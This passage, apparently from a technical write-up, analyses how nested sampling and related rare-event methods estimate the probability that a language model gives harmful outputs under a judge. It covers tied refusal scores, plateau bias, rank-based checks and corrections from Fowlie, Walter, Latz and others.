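A replacement that is still nearly a copy of its parent is a fair draw from above the level, because the parent was. But 1,000 live points that include many near-copies carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, so √(|ln p|/n) underestimates the standard error. In the extreme case, where every move fails, the run can never get past the best score among its first n outputs.

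Separate regions cause larger errors. Suppose one output in 10,000 opens by complying and the rest open with a refusal. Every complying output is harmful and no refusal is, so the true p is 10⁻⁴. The refusals still vary in score, and the moves never change an opening. With 1,000 live points, about 90% of runs start without a complying output. In these runs, the live points move to higher-scoring refusals but never reach the event, and the upper bound e^(−K/n) eventually drops below p. In most of the other runs, exactly one of the first live points complies. Its descendants gradually replace the refusals, and the estimate averages about 1/1,000, ten times too high.

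The mean over many runs is correct, but the estimate from a single run will probably be far too low. The climb is no more likely to find complying outputs than the 1,000 simple draws it began with. Allowing cuts at the very start improves this a little. With 20 moves per replacement, the run has made about 184,000 moves by the time the estimate of X falls to 10⁻⁴. If outputs are 200 tokens long, about 900 of these moves are fresh starts, which roughly doubles the chance of finding a complying output.

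### Testing the replacements by rank

*Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics* (Fowlie, Handley and Su, 2020) proposes a check that needs only one run and no knowledge of the right answer. When a replacement joins the n − 1 survivors, all n points should be independent draws from the same distribution, so the replacement has probability 1/n of taking each rank by score. Over thousands of removals, these insertion ranks should be uniform. If they cluster near the bottom or top, the replacements score too low or too high, respectively.

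A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the observed ranks and the uniform one, and converts it into a p-value, which is small when the ranks are far from uniform. This p-value is unrelated to the harm probability p. A failure that lasts for only part of the run could go undetected among thousands of good ranks, so Fowlie and colleagues also test each stretch of n removals separately, take the smallest p-value and correct it for the number of stretches.

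They tried the test on functions with known evidence, using 1,000 live points and 100 runs per setting. MultiNest draws new points from ellipsoids fitted around the live points. If the ellipsoids are too tight, they miss the low-scoring edge of the allowed region, and the new points score too high. On a 50-dimensional Gaussian, with no safety margin around the ellipsoids, MultiNest overestimated the evidence by a factor of nearly 60, and the stretch-by-stretch test gave a typical p-value of about 10⁻³⁴.

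PolyChord is closer to the text sampler, because it makes each new point through a series of moves from a live point. With the recommended 100 moves, its estimate of the evidence for the same Gaussian was correct to within its error. With 50 moves, the estimate was about 12 times too low, and the test did not detect the problem (the typical p-value was 0.49). With a single move in 30 dimensions, the estimate was about 10²¹ times too high, and the test gave p-values near 10⁻⁹. Too few moves can therefore bias the estimate in either direction, and a run with moderately too few can still pass the test.

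The reason is probably that a near-copy of a randomly chosen survivor ranks right next to its parent. The parent's rank is random, so the copy's rank looks random too. This is a serious gap for text, because the regeneration move tends to produce near-copies. The test also compares new points only with existing ones, so it cannot detect a region that is missing from both. In the example with complying openings, the 90% of runs that miss the event would pass the test.

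The test can also give a small p-value when a run's estimate is correct. On one two-dimensional function, PolyChord with a single move gave a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the correct evidence. *An Order Statistics Post-Mortem on LIGO-Virgo GWTC-2 Events Analysed with Nested Sampling* (2022), which applies the test to gravitational-wave analyses, says that an isolated small p-value does not necessarily mean a run is faulty, but that mostly small p-values suggest a systematic problem. Among runs on all 313 StrongREJECT requests, about three would have p-values below 0.01 by chance. Checking many runs together can reveal a real fault. In *Importance nested sampling with normalising flows* (2023), the p-values from 50 runs per setting were clearly not uniform on two problems where the sampler overestimated the evidence.

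A more direct check for too few moves is to double their number and see whether the estimate changes.

### Judges that make lucky mistakes

The description so far assumes that each output has a fixed harm score, but a judge that samples its own answer may score the same text differently each time. The algorithm scores each output only once, when the model writes it, so an output that is overrated by chance stays in the sample longer than equally harmful outputs that are scored accurately. Many of the outputs that remain at the highest score levels may therefore be there because the judge happened to overrate them.

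Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and the judge wrongly scores one harmless output in 10,000 above the threshold. The probability of a score above the threshold is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a hundred times the true rate of harm. A perfect run would estimate that number, and simple sampling with the same judge would converge on it too. About 99% of the final live points would be harmless. Missing one harmful output in ten would have a much smaller effect, by itself lowering the estimate by only 10%.

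Scoring an output several times and keeping the highest score makes the bias worse. A deterministic judge removes the random variation, but it repeats the same error whenever it grades the same text, so the run accumulates texts that the judge scores too high. It helps to have people, or a more reliable judge, read the final live points. If 20% of them are harmful, then 0.2 times the run's estimate estimates the probability that an output is harmful and scores above the threshold. This only works if the final points are reasonably independent, since the judge may misgrade a hundred descendants of one output for the same reason.

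### Score-guided sampling on language models

Dorman and colleagues, physicists at the University of Nottingham, tested the regeneration move on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They gave it the opening of a story about a rhinoceros and had it write 100 more tokens. They used two scores. One was the automated readability index, which uses the length of words and sentences to estimate the reading age a text requires; longer ones raise the score. University-level text counts as unwanted behaviour for a model that writes children's stories. The other score was the log-probability of the text.

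Their method has no rising level. It multiplies the probability of each output by e^(−λφ), where φ is the score and λ is a bias that they choose. A negative λ favours high scores. In place of a hard threshold, a regenerated output with score φ′ replaces one with score φ with probability

min(1, e^(−λ(φ′ − φ))).

When λ is negative, a lower-scoring output can still be accepted, with a probability that shrinks as the drop in score grows. Dorman and colleagues increased the bias in ten steps in each direction, with 400,000 moves at each step, and added 200,000 simple samples. They combined all the samples using the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a standard technique from chemistry that removes the effect of the biases and recovers the original distribution. For each score, this took about eight million outputs and 400 million generated tokens. They gave simple sampling the same number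 of tokens, enough for 4.2 million full outputs.

Simple sampling left many of the extreme score ranges empty. The guided method filled them in, producing estimates orders of magnitude lower than simple sampling could reach, with much narrower relative error bars. Dorman and colleagues repeated the calculation with half the moves. In the far tails, the two results sometimes differed by about as much as the estimate itself, and they conclude that those values are probably of the right order of magnitude.

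Chains with a strong bias toward difficult text often got stuck on passages that repeat the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The readability formula treats the repeated syllables as one very long word, so it scored these passages as highly advanced prose, much as a harm judge might give a harmless text a high score. Almost any change to such a passage lowered its score, so the chain stayed there. Dorman and colleagues suggest running chains with different biases side by side and letting them swap outputs, so that a stuck chain can move to a different output.

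Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, object that nobody had independent values for those far tails. They tried the approach on events whose probabilities they could verify. Each event was the appearance of a particular token in a ten-token output from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. To get the reference values, they generated about a million ordinary outputs and, for each one, added up the probabilities that the model gave the token at each step until it appeared. Every output contributes to the reference value this way, even if the token never appears.

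The average log-probability of the target token over the output guided the chains. Each event had a budget of 128,000 outputs: ten chains at ten biases with 1,219 moves per combination, plus 6,090 simple samples and the ten starting outputs. The expected hits in the table were calculated from the reference values.

| Token | Reference probability | Expected hits in 128,000 simple samples | Share of hits, guided | Estimate, guided |
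|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The guided chains produced the first token only 1.7 times as often as ordinary sampling, and the second 5.8 times as often. They produced none of the three events rarer than 10⁻⁵, and simple sampling would most likely have missed them too. Yang and colleagues warn that chains can fail like this and still pass the Gelman–Rubin check, which Dorman and colleagues use to decide whether chains have run long enough. The check measures whether separate chains agree, so chains can pass it when they have all missed the event.

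The comparison disadvantaged the method in some respects. At each bias, Dorman and colleagues had used about 60 times as many outputs and over 30 times as many moves per chain as Yang and colleagues. Dorman and colleagues also say that good biases must be found by experiment for each problem, whereas Yang and colleagues used one fixed schedule for all five tokens. Longer chains or a tuned schedule might have reached the rarer tokens. Yang and colleagues were also promoting their own method, based on importance sampling, which came within a factor of about 1.5 on every event in somewhat less computing time.

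Nested sampling would not need a schedule of biases, because the live points' scores set each new level. It would still depend on a regeneration move that finds better outputs and a score that distinguishes them from worse ones. The score in this test was favourable because it differed for almost every output, including those that missed the event. A judge that gives nearly every refusal a 0 guides the search much less.

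## How plateaus distort the estimate

Tied scores leave the search without guidance, and they also break the formula that turns a count of removals into a probability. The formula fails even if every replacement is an exact draw from above the level, so we assume exact draws from here on.

Take an invented judge with five scores:

| Harm score | Probability of exactly this score | Probability of a higher score |
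|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0 |

Outputs that score 0.75 or more count as harmful, so p = 0.001. Because X counts only scores above a level, p is the value of X at 0.5, the highest score outside the event. At 0.75, X is only 0.0001. Without ties, p would equal X at 0.75, because "above 0.75" and "0.75 or above" would have the same probability.

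### The step that fails

The usual formula assumes that U, the remaining probability at a random output's score, is uniform between 0 and 1. With this judge, U equals 0.01 for 99% of outputs and never falls between 0.01 and 1. Even if the judge ranked all the other outputs finely, making U uniform below 0.01, U would still equal 0.01 for 99% of outputs.

Latz and colleagues prove that, in general, if a plateau has probability Δ and the outputs above it have probability β, then U has a point mass of size Δ at β and a gap from β to β + Δ. Outside such gaps, U is still uniform.

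Suppose a run starts with 1,000 live points, of which about 990 score 0. Removing the first of these sets the level to 0 and lowers X from 1 to about 0.01. Removing the other 989 changes neither the level nor X. But the formula lowers ln X by 1/1,000 for each removal, so after 990 removals its estimate of X is e^(−0.99), or about 0.37.

*Nested sampling with plateaus* (Fowlie, Handley and Su, 2020) explains that the estimate is too high because the run makes too few removals. When scores are finely ranked, some replacements land just above the level, soon become the lowest points and must be removed too. Bringing X down to 0.01 then takes about 4,605 removals, made up of the 990 original points and about 3,615 replacements. When the bottom 99% of outputs tie, every replacement lands above the tie and can't be the lowest point until the plateau is empty, so the run clears the same 99% of the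 probability with only 990 removals.

Skilling knew in 2006 that ties make the ranking ambiguous, and proposed breaking them with an extra label on each point. He also warned that a wide plateau gives no guidance toward higher values. According to Fowlie and colleagues, Skilling did not explicitly say that plateaus violate an assumption of the method, although Murray mentioned it in *Advances in Markov chain Monte Carlo methods* (2007). Riley, in a 2019 thesis on neutron stars, and Schittenhelm and Wacker, in *Nested Sampling And Likelihood Plateaus* (2020), later independently demonstrated it formally.

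### The integral is still correct

Schittenhelm and Wacker prove that the sorted sum nested sampling uses to compute an average is still correct when there are plateaus. The usual justification for the sum fails in this case because it assumes that U is uniform.

The invented judge shows the same thing on a small scale. Its average harm score, computed directly from the table, is 0.003775. The sorted version multiplies each step of 0.25 in the score by the probability of scoring above it:

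0.25 × (0.01 + 0.004 + 0.001 + 0.0001) = 0.003775.

Ties cause no error here because the values of X are exact. A run has to estimate these values from its removals, and with those estimates the same sum is about 0.178, which is 47 times too high.

### The size of the bias

Let f be the plateau's share of the remaining probability at the moment the run reaches it. On average, nf of the n live points lie on the plateau. Each needs one removal, because its replacement must score strictly higher, so the usual formula multiplies X by e^(−f). The true compression is 1 − f, the share of the remaining probability that lies above the plateau. The estimate is therefore too high by a factor of

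e^(−f) / (1 − f).

For small f, this factor is about 1 + f²/2. In the beam problem of Latz and colleagues, about 0.7% of beams tied, so the bias is around 0.002%. The estimate is too high by a factor of 1.5 at f = 2/3, 37 at f = 0.99, and 368 at f = 0.999.

The bias grows so fast because e^(−f) never falls below 1/e. Clearing a plateau can therefore lower the estimate of X by a factor of at most 2.7, however much probability the plateau holds. The extreme case is a judge that only answers yes or no. Every harmless output then lies on one plateau, so f is 1 − p and the uncorrected estimate is about 0.37 for any rare event, whether p is 10⁻³ or 10⁻³⁰.

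Schittenhelm and Wacker measured the bias in a test where an unknown number is equally likely to lie anywhere between −3 and 3, and an instrument whose error never exceeds 1 reads 0.5. Values outside the range from −0.5 to 1.5 are then impossible and have likelihood zero, which puts two thirds of the prior on a plateau. The true log-evidence is −1.7916. Over 6,000 runs with 500 live points each, the nested sampling estimates averaged −1.3582, which is too high by 0.433. Fowlie and colleagues later derived the bias formula, which predicts 0.432 for this test.

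The true value was more than two of the run's own error bars from the estimate in all 6,000 runs, and using more live points did not help. A companion test with the same prior and reading had no plateau because it used ordinary Gaussian noise. Its average was off by only 0.003, and the true value was within two error bars in 82% of runs.

Fowlie and colleagues describe plateaus in physics that arise when researchers assign a likelihood of zero to every parameter value that contradicts some basic observation. A judge that scores every refusal 0 creates a similar plateau among a language model's outputs.

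Latz and colleagues' general-use algorithm still has this bias. They adopt the tie-handling that Fowlie and colleagues proposed, but their pseudocode multiplies X by e^(−1/n) for every removal, tied or not, so each plateau again multiplies X by e^(−f). They say this is correct to first order in f if the plateau is not too large, but f is usually close to 1 for the refusals of a safety-trained model.

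### The five-valued judge worked through

To reach the event, a run with the invented judge has to clear three plateaus. The value of f for each is its probability divided by everything that remains when the run gets there, so the plateau at 0.25 has f = 0.006/0.01 = 0.6. With 1,000 live points, the expected figures are:

| Plateau cleared | f | Removals | True X afterwards | Estimated X afterwards |
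|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 990 | 0.01 | 0.372 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 600 | 0.004 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 750 | 0.001 | 0.096 |

The run ends after about 2,340 removals with an estimate of 0.096, when the true probability is 0.001. The refusals inflate the estimate by a factor of 37, and the two smaller plateaus inflate it by another factor of 2.6.

The user could not detect this distortion from the output. The standard error formula gives an uncertainty of about 5% and a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.106. Repeating the run would make the estimate look even more reliable, because separate runs would differ by only about 2%. The spread is this small because the number of tied points varies less than a Poisson count does.

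The bias also hides differences between models. Suppose a second model refuses often enough that 99.99% of its outputs score 0, and the rest are spread over the four higher scores in the same proportions as the first model's. Its true p is 10⁻⁵, a hundred times lower than the first model's, but its uncorrected estimate is 0.095, too close to the first model's 0.096 to distinguish in a run with 1,000 live points.

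With this judge, the estimate cannot fall below e⁻³, or about 0.05, for any model, because three plateaus lie below the event and each accounts for at most n removals. The nine-valued StrongREJECT rubric has six scores below the same threshold of 0.75, so the lower limit is e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025.

### Replacements that may tie with the level

All of this assumes that a replacement must score strictly above the current level. Some programs also accept a replacement that scores exactly at that level. The two rules are equivalent unless the scores have plateaus, in which case they give errors in opposite directions.

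If ties are allowed, the replacement for a tied point lands back on the plateau with probability f. The algorithm must then remove it too, and its own replacement may tie again. Each tied point therefore leads to an average of

1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f)

removals, and the whole plateau takes nf/(1 − f) of them instead of nf. Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, gives the distribution of the count under both rules and credits Simonnet with the version that allows ties. Walter does not go on to a bias factor, but substituting the expected count into e^(−K/n) gives one. The estimated compression becomes e^(−f/(1−f)), and the ratio of the estimate to the truth is

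e^(−f/(1−f)) / (1 − f).

This is below 1 for every f above zero, so the estimate is now too low:

| f | True compression | Estimated, strictly above | Estimated, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.368 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.513 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.407 | 0.00012 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.372 | 10⁻⁴³ |

For wide plateaus, the underestimate is far worse than the overestimate. With the invented judge and 1,000 live points, a run that allows ties would make about 103,500 removals, 99,000 of them among outputs that score 0, and would estimate p at about 10⁻⁴⁵. The true value is 0.001, but the same model and judge give 0.096 if the program uses ">" and 10⁻⁴⁵ if it uses "≥". For a safety test, the underestimate is more dangerous because it makes a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries look safe.

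Walter tested both counts on a simulated particle that starts near one region and may or may not reach another before falling back. The time steps are so large that about 60% of paths fall back at once, and these all share the lowest score. The true probability of reaching the far region is 0.068. With 300 live points, the two rules should differ by about 276 removals, and over 10,000 runs Walter observed a difference of 250 to 300. By the formulas above, ignoring the plateau would give an estimate of about 0.094 under the strict rule and 0.037 with ties allowed. Walter's plots confirm that the uncorrected estimates are inconsistent, meaning they do not approach the true probability as the number of live points grows.

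Fowlie and colleagues checked which rule seven programs used, in the versions current around 2020:

| Program | A replacement must score | Breaks ties with labels |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNest, PolyChord | above the level | no |
| nestle, dynesty, DIAMONDS | at or above the level | no |
| DNest4, Skilling's own program | above the level | yes |

Their general statement that plateaus make nested sampling overestimate the evidence fits MultiNest and PolyChord. If nestle, dynesty and DIAMONDS follow the rule in the table exactly, they should underestimate the evidence instead.

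MultiNest and PolyChord also let the user set a floor, and they treat any point below it as having no prior probability. Placing the refusals below that floor would remove the largest plateau, but the run would then estimate how often an output is harmful among those that score above 0, rather than among all outputs. For the invented judge, the correct value of that estimate is 0.1.

### Plateaus at the bottom, in the middle and at the top

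The largest plateau is usually at the lowest score, because that is the score a judge gives to refusals. Every run has to cross this plateau, and the error from crossing it carries over to every later estimate of X.

The same formula applies to plateaus in the middle of the scale, with f as the plateau's share of the outputs that remain when the run reaches it. The plateau at 0.5 holds only 0.3% of the invented model's outputs, but that is three quarters of those remaining, so it nearly doubles the estimate. A plateau at the bottom of the scale with the same 0.3% of outputs would change the estimate by less than a thousandth of a percent.

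A plateau at the top doesn't distort the estimate if it lies entirely inside the event and the run stops as soon as every live point is in the event. By then the run has passed every score below the threshold, and there is no need to rank the harmful outputs against each other. With the invented judge, ties at 0.75 and at 1 therefore have no effect on the estimate of p. A program that ignored the threshold and kept going would also clear the plateau at 0.75 and estimate the probability of a score of 1 instead. Once every live point scored 1, it would either search forever for a higher score or, if it allowed ties, keep replacing outputs that score 1 with others that score 1 while its estimate shrank toward zero.

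Top plateaus cause errors when the goal is to estimate the evidence. Schittenhelm and Wacker capped a Gaussian likelihood so that about 16% of the prior shared the maximum value. Their runs had to stop once all the live points were on that plateau, and the calculation left out the probability that these points still represented. The average log-evidence was −4.583 instead of −3.579, which makes the evidence 2.7 times too low. Using ten times as many live points gave almost the same result. Fowlie and colleagues show that adding the missing part back, as MultiNest does, removes the error. A harm estimate doesn't have this error, because the probability that the final live points represent is p, the quantity being estimated.

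A run can also stop at the lowest score as if it had reached the highest. MultiNest treats a run as finished when all the live points share one likelihood. The invented judge would give all 100 live points a 0 in about 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a program with this rule would then stop before removing any of them.

### Why scores on text always have ties

Each possible output has some probability, so every score a language model can reach is, strictly speaking, a plateau. How much this matters in practice depends on how large f gets.

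Some of these plateaus are large no matter which judge is used. If a model answers a request with the same one-sentence refusal 30% of the time, even a judge that gave every distinct text its own score would produce a plateau of probability 0.3. If that plateau were at the bottom of the scale, it would raise the estimate by about 6%. Rounding creates more ties. Computers store scores to finite precision, as Skilling notes, and a judge that scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 has only 101 possible scores.

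Many small plateaus can add up to a large bias. Suppose each score is a plateau that holds a tenth of the probability remaining when the run reaches it. Crossing one plateau raises the estimate by only 0.5%, but a run must cross about 131 of them to reach a one-in-a-million event, and together they double the estimate. By comparison, the random error of a run with 1,000 live points is 12%. If each plateau held a hundredth of the remaining probability, the total bias would be about 7%.

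Walter's second test has dozens of plateaus, many of them large. It is a logic puzzle with 75 true-or-false variables and 325 conditions, and an assignment's score is the number of conditions it meets. About 6 in 10²⁰ assignments meet them all. Without ties, a run would need about 44 removals per live point to reach such an assignment. With ties allowed, Walter's runs took about 170, and from that number the usual formula would give an estimate too low by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰.

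A tie that is negligible at the start of a run can also become important near the end. Suppose that p is 10⁻⁹ and that one text, perhaps a stock answer the model has memorised, has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁹ and scores just below the threshold. At the start, its share of the remaining probability is 9 × 10⁻⁹ and it has no effect. By the time the level reaches it, the remaining probability X is 10⁻⁸ and the text's share f is 0.9, so the estimate under the strict rule is four times too high. A million ordinary samples from the model would have less than a 1% chance of including that text.

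## Corrections for plateaus and their limits

A program can handle tied scores by breaking the ties at random, by estimating the probability of each plateau before the run begins, or by removing all the tied points together and adjusting the probability calculation. Each of these methods can remove the bias. But the run still has to find outputs that score above the plateau, and when nearly every output is a refusal, that takes about as many draws as simple sampling.

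### Breaking ties with random labels

Skilling broke ties by giving each live point a label, such as a random number between 0 and 1, and adding a small multiple of the label to the score. Two refusals that both score 0 then rank by their labels. When estimating the evidence, the multiple has to be tiny so that it doesn't change the sum. An estimate of p uses only the ranking, so the labels could add as much as 0.24 to StrongREJECT grades, which are 0.25 apart, without changing the order of outputs with different grades.

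The labels make U uniform again, so the usual formula holds. The invented judge gives 99% of outputs a score of 0, so a refusal with label u now has U = 0.01 + 0.99(1 − u), which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.01 and 1.

Every output needs a fresh random label. Skilling also suggested using a hash, a number computed from the point itself, as the label. But Fowlie and colleagues report Murray's observation that hashes fail in discrete spaces, where the same point can come up twice. If a model repeats a stock refusal, each copy gets the same hash, so the copies still form a plateau.

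The drawback of labels is the cost of replacements. Suppose the level stands at score 0 with label 0.9. Any refusal whose own label exceeds 0.9 still passes, whatever its text, so the sampler has to keep drawing from the whole plateau and reject nine refusals in ten. Let β be the probability that an output scores above the bottom plateau, here 0.01. When the remaining probability is X, a replacement takes 1/X draws on average, and the run makes n dX/X removals while X falls by dX. Clearing the plateau by rejection therefore takes

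∫ n dX/X² (from β to 1) = n(1/β − 1)

draws, or 99,000 for the invented judge with 1,000 live points.

Programs that try to avoid these rejections can miss acceptable points. MultiNest shrinks its ellipsoids as X falls, but acceptable points still lie all over the plateau, so the ellipsoids exclude some of them. PolyChord looks for the edge of the allowed region by stepping outward from a live point, and an unlucky label can make it stop too early. Fowlie and colleagues suggest treating the label as an extra coordinate, so that the allowed region shrinks only along that coordinate. For text, a copied output would keep its label while the model rewrites it, and the label would change in separate moves.

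### Measuring the plateau first

Schittenhelm and Wacker proposed separating out the plateaus before nested sampling starts. Their method draws m samples and uses the share that lies on each plateau to estimate that plateau's probability. The other samples become the live points of an ordinary run, which starts with X equal to their share of the m samples instead of 1. The evidence is the result of this run plus the sum of each plateau's share times its likelihood.

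They compared this with random labels on a five-dimensional problem. The prior was a Gaussian with standard deviation 2 in every direction, and the likelihood was 1 plus a Gaussian bump, capped at 1.01. The cap created a plateau at the top containing about 19.4% of the prior. For the labels, they added uniform noise of up to ±10⁻³, ±10⁻⁵ or ±10⁻⁷ to each likelihood value. Each run used 50, 100 or 500 live points and a budget of 10 or 40 likelihood evaluations per live point.

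Splitting and adding noise both converged to the true evidence, about 1.0027, but splitting got closer for the same number of evaluations. This held at both budgets, over 200 runs per setting. Smaller noise worked better than larger noise, although even the smallest did not match splitting.

The test favours splitting because the plateau at the top supplies about a fifth of the evidence, and the first batch of samples measures it immediately, whereas a run with labels has to climb to it. Refusals are at the bottom of the scale, so splitting them off only corrects the starting value of X. If a judge tied the refusals but ranked everything else finely, 1,000 draws from a model that refuses 99% of the time would leave about ten live points for the climb. If the judge has only five grades, every score is a plateau, and the initial count measures all five, including the harmful ones, which leaves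 nothing to estimate by nested sampling.

### Removing tied points together

The method of Fowlie and colleagues doesn't require knowing in advance which scores are plateaus:

1. Find the lowest score among the live points and all the points that share it.
2. Remove these points one at a time without replacing them. At each removal, multiply X by e^(−1/k), where k is the number of live points just before it.
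3. Draw new outputs above that score until there are n live points again.

Suppose six of ten live points score 0. The usual method multiplies X by e^(−1/10) six times, which gives 0.55. If the count of live points instead drops by one after each removal, the exponents are −1/10, −1/9, −1/8, −1/7, −1/6 and −1/5, which add up to −0.846, so X falls to 0.43. Four of the ten points lie above the plateau, so a direct count would give 0.4.

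To see why this works in general, recall that with k live points, a removal shrinks X by an average factor of k/(k + 1). If q of n points tie, the factors are

n/(n + 1) × (n − 1)/n × … × (n − q + 1)/(n − q + 2).

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving

(n − q + 1)/(n + 1) = 1 − q/(n + 1).

The logarithmic version in the steps above gives nearly the same result, because 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − q + 1) is close to ln(n/(n − q)) unless very few points remain. Both versions therefore give about 1 − q/n, the share of live points above the plateau. If no scores tie, q is 1 and the method is ordinary nested sampling.

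With the invented judge and 1,000 live points, the expected counts of tied points are 990, 600 and 750. The corrected X after the refusals is 0.0105. The correction lowers the final estimate of p from 0.096 to 0.00105, and the true value is 0.001. Most of the remaining 5% excess comes from the first plateau, which leaves only ten points above it.

Multiplying by exactly 1 − q/n at each score removes this excess too. Walter proves that this estimate is correct on average, and that no other unbiased estimate from the same run has a smaller variance. In the test with the simulated particle, the estimate averaged 0.068 over 10,000 runs, the same as the reference value. Fowlie and colleagues mention this version but prefer their own, which treats tied and untied points the same way.

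They tested their correction on the problem in which two thirds of the prior has likelihood zero, where the usual method overestimates the log-evidence by 0.43. In 1,000 runs with 500 live points each, the corrected estimates formed a bell curve around the true value, and their spread matched the error bars from single runs.

Their other test has many plateaus. They call it the wedding cake because its likelihood looks like a stack of square tiers in two dimensions. In the version they illustrate, each tier holds 30% of the remaining probability, so a run with 100 live points should drop to about 70 on each tier before the refill. By the bias formula, an uncorrected run's overestimate of X would grow by about 6% per tier, making the estimate about three times too high after 20 tiers. The corrected method recovers the right answer. An ordinary random number generator can draw points exactly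 from the region above any tier, so the test checks the arithmetic separately from the sampler. The plateaus in both tests are narrow compared with the 99% or more that refusals can occupy.

The analysis program anesthetic can also apply the correction to finished runs from MultiNest and PolyChord. Both programs draw every replacement strictly above the level, so replacing tied points one at a time leaves the same kind of live points as removing them all first. Therefore, only the values of X need recalculating.

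Ties can also arise when the score is continuous. In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) studied random paths scored by the highest point they reach. Each new path copies a parent up to the parent's first point above the current level, then continues at random. If that point is also the parent's highest and the new path never rises above it, the two tie. Likewise, a copied text has the same score as its parent if every regeneration move fails. Their algorithm removes all K tied paths and multiplies the estimate by (n − K)/n, where n is the number of paths. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any score and any n.

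On a test problem with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, it gave the right value with 10 to 200 paths. A version that removed exactly one path at a time, even when several tied, averaged 1.4 × 10⁻¹², almost a hundred times too low. Bréhier and colleagues attribute the low values to the extra iterations, each of which shrinks the estimate. Nested sampling under the strict rule gives estimates that are too high instead.

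### An algorithm that keeps the live count fixed

Latz and colleagues present their Algorithm 2.1 as the method of Fowlie and colleagues, and it does remove and refill the live points in the same way. The difference is its fixed factor for each removal:

| Algorithm | Factor for each removal | X after 990 of 1,000 points tie |
|---|---|---|
| Fowlie and colleagues | e^(−1/current live count) | 0.0105 |
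| Latz and colleagues | e^(−1/n) | 0.372 |

Latz and colleagues compute the factors in a separate loop after sampling ends, and that loop doesn't track how many points were live at each removal. Recording that number with each removed point would fix this without new sampling.

The paper presents the claim behind the algorithm, that X is about e^(−q/n) after q tied removals, as an unproven hypothesis and leaves a rigorous proof to future work. Its proof sketch works only for small plateaus, and no proof could extend the claim to wide ones, because adding live points doesn't remove the bias. For the case where every live point shares the top score, the sketch treats e^(−n/(n+1)) as roughly 1, although it is about 0.37 for large n.

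One of Latz and colleagues' test problems has a score made up entirely of plateaus. A random walker starts in one corner of a labyrinth on a 12 × 12 grid and takes 100 steps, each in a random direction that the walls allow. The event is reaching the exit in the opposite corner. The score is the walker's smallest distance from the exit, counted in steps and negated so that closer walks score higher. They drew replacement points by rejection sampling, so the draws were exact. They made 25 runs with each of 3, 9 and 25 live points and plotted the estimates against a brute-force value from a million walks.

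Such a score ranks the failed walks, so it guides the climb far better than a record of whether the walker escaped. But the fixed live count should still bias the estimate. The exit is at least 22 steps away. If it is exactly 22, the true probability is 10⁻⁴ (an invented figure), and each step closer keeps the same share of the remaining walks, then each of the 22 plateaus has f = 0.34. Together they make the estimate about 5.4 times too high, an error of 1.7 in ln p. With 3 live points, the random error of a single run would be about as large, so a test with so few could easily miss the bias. With 25 live points, the random error would be only 0.6.

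### Crossing a wide plateau by simple sampling

Even a correct formula can't make up for a lack of outputs above the plateau. The n initial live points are independent draws from the model, and each scores above the bottom plateau with probability β. The corrected factor 1 − q/n is the share of them that do. This is the simple-sampling estimate of β from n outputs, with the same relative error:

√((1 − β)/(nβ)) ≈ 1/√(nβ).

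For the invented judge, β = 0.01 and 1,000 live points give an error of 31%, because the estimate is based on only about ten outputs. Later steps can't reduce this error, since they only estimate how the probability above the plateau divides further.

Random labels appear to do better, with an error of √(|ln β|/n), or 6.8%. But by rejection they need 100,000 outputs, including the initial 1,000. Walter shows how to use the same draws more efficiently. If r draws land on the plateau before n have landed above it, the best unbiased estimate of β is (n − 1)/(n − 1 + r). This is simple sampling that stops after a fixed number of successes instead of a fixed number of draws. For β = 0.01, the methods compare as follows:

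| Method | Outputs used to estimate β | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Removing tied points together | 1,000 | 31% |
| Simple sampling | 1,000 | 31% |
| Random labels, by rejection | 100,000 | 6.8% |
| Walter's estimate from the same draws | 100,000 | 3.1% |
| Simple sampling | 100,000 | 3.1% |

Walter saw the effect of narrow passages in the logic puzzle, where at some scores only about 1% of the remaining assignments scored higher. With 1,000 live points, each such score added an error of about 32% under the strict rule. The estimate from runs that allowed ties had a total error of about 18%, but such runs use many more draws.

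Copying live points doesn't avoid the problem. The regeneration move obeys detailed balance, so it carries as much probability up from the plateau as down onto it. The downward flow can't exceed β, the total probability above the plateau, so a move from a randomly chosen refusal lands above the plateau with probability at most β/(1 − β), practically the same as for a fresh draw. Some refusals may be much closer than others to a harmful answer, but the flat score can't be used to identify them.

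Combining labels with copying can therefore make a run look much more accurate than it is. With β = 10⁻⁴, 1,000 live points and 20 moves per replacement, clearing the plateau takes about 184,000 moves, compared with ten million draws by rejection. The standard formula gives an error of 9.6%. But the moves find at most about 18 outputs above the plateau, and the initial draws contribute another 0.1 on average. Nearly all the live points that clear the plateau are copies of these outputs, and a count of 18 has a relative error of about 24%.

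This also limits how much computation nested sampling can save. Estimating β with relative error r takes about 1/(βr²) outputs, and estimating p by simple sampling takes about 1/(pr²). Even if the rest of the climb were free and exact, the saving could not exceed a factor of

β/p.

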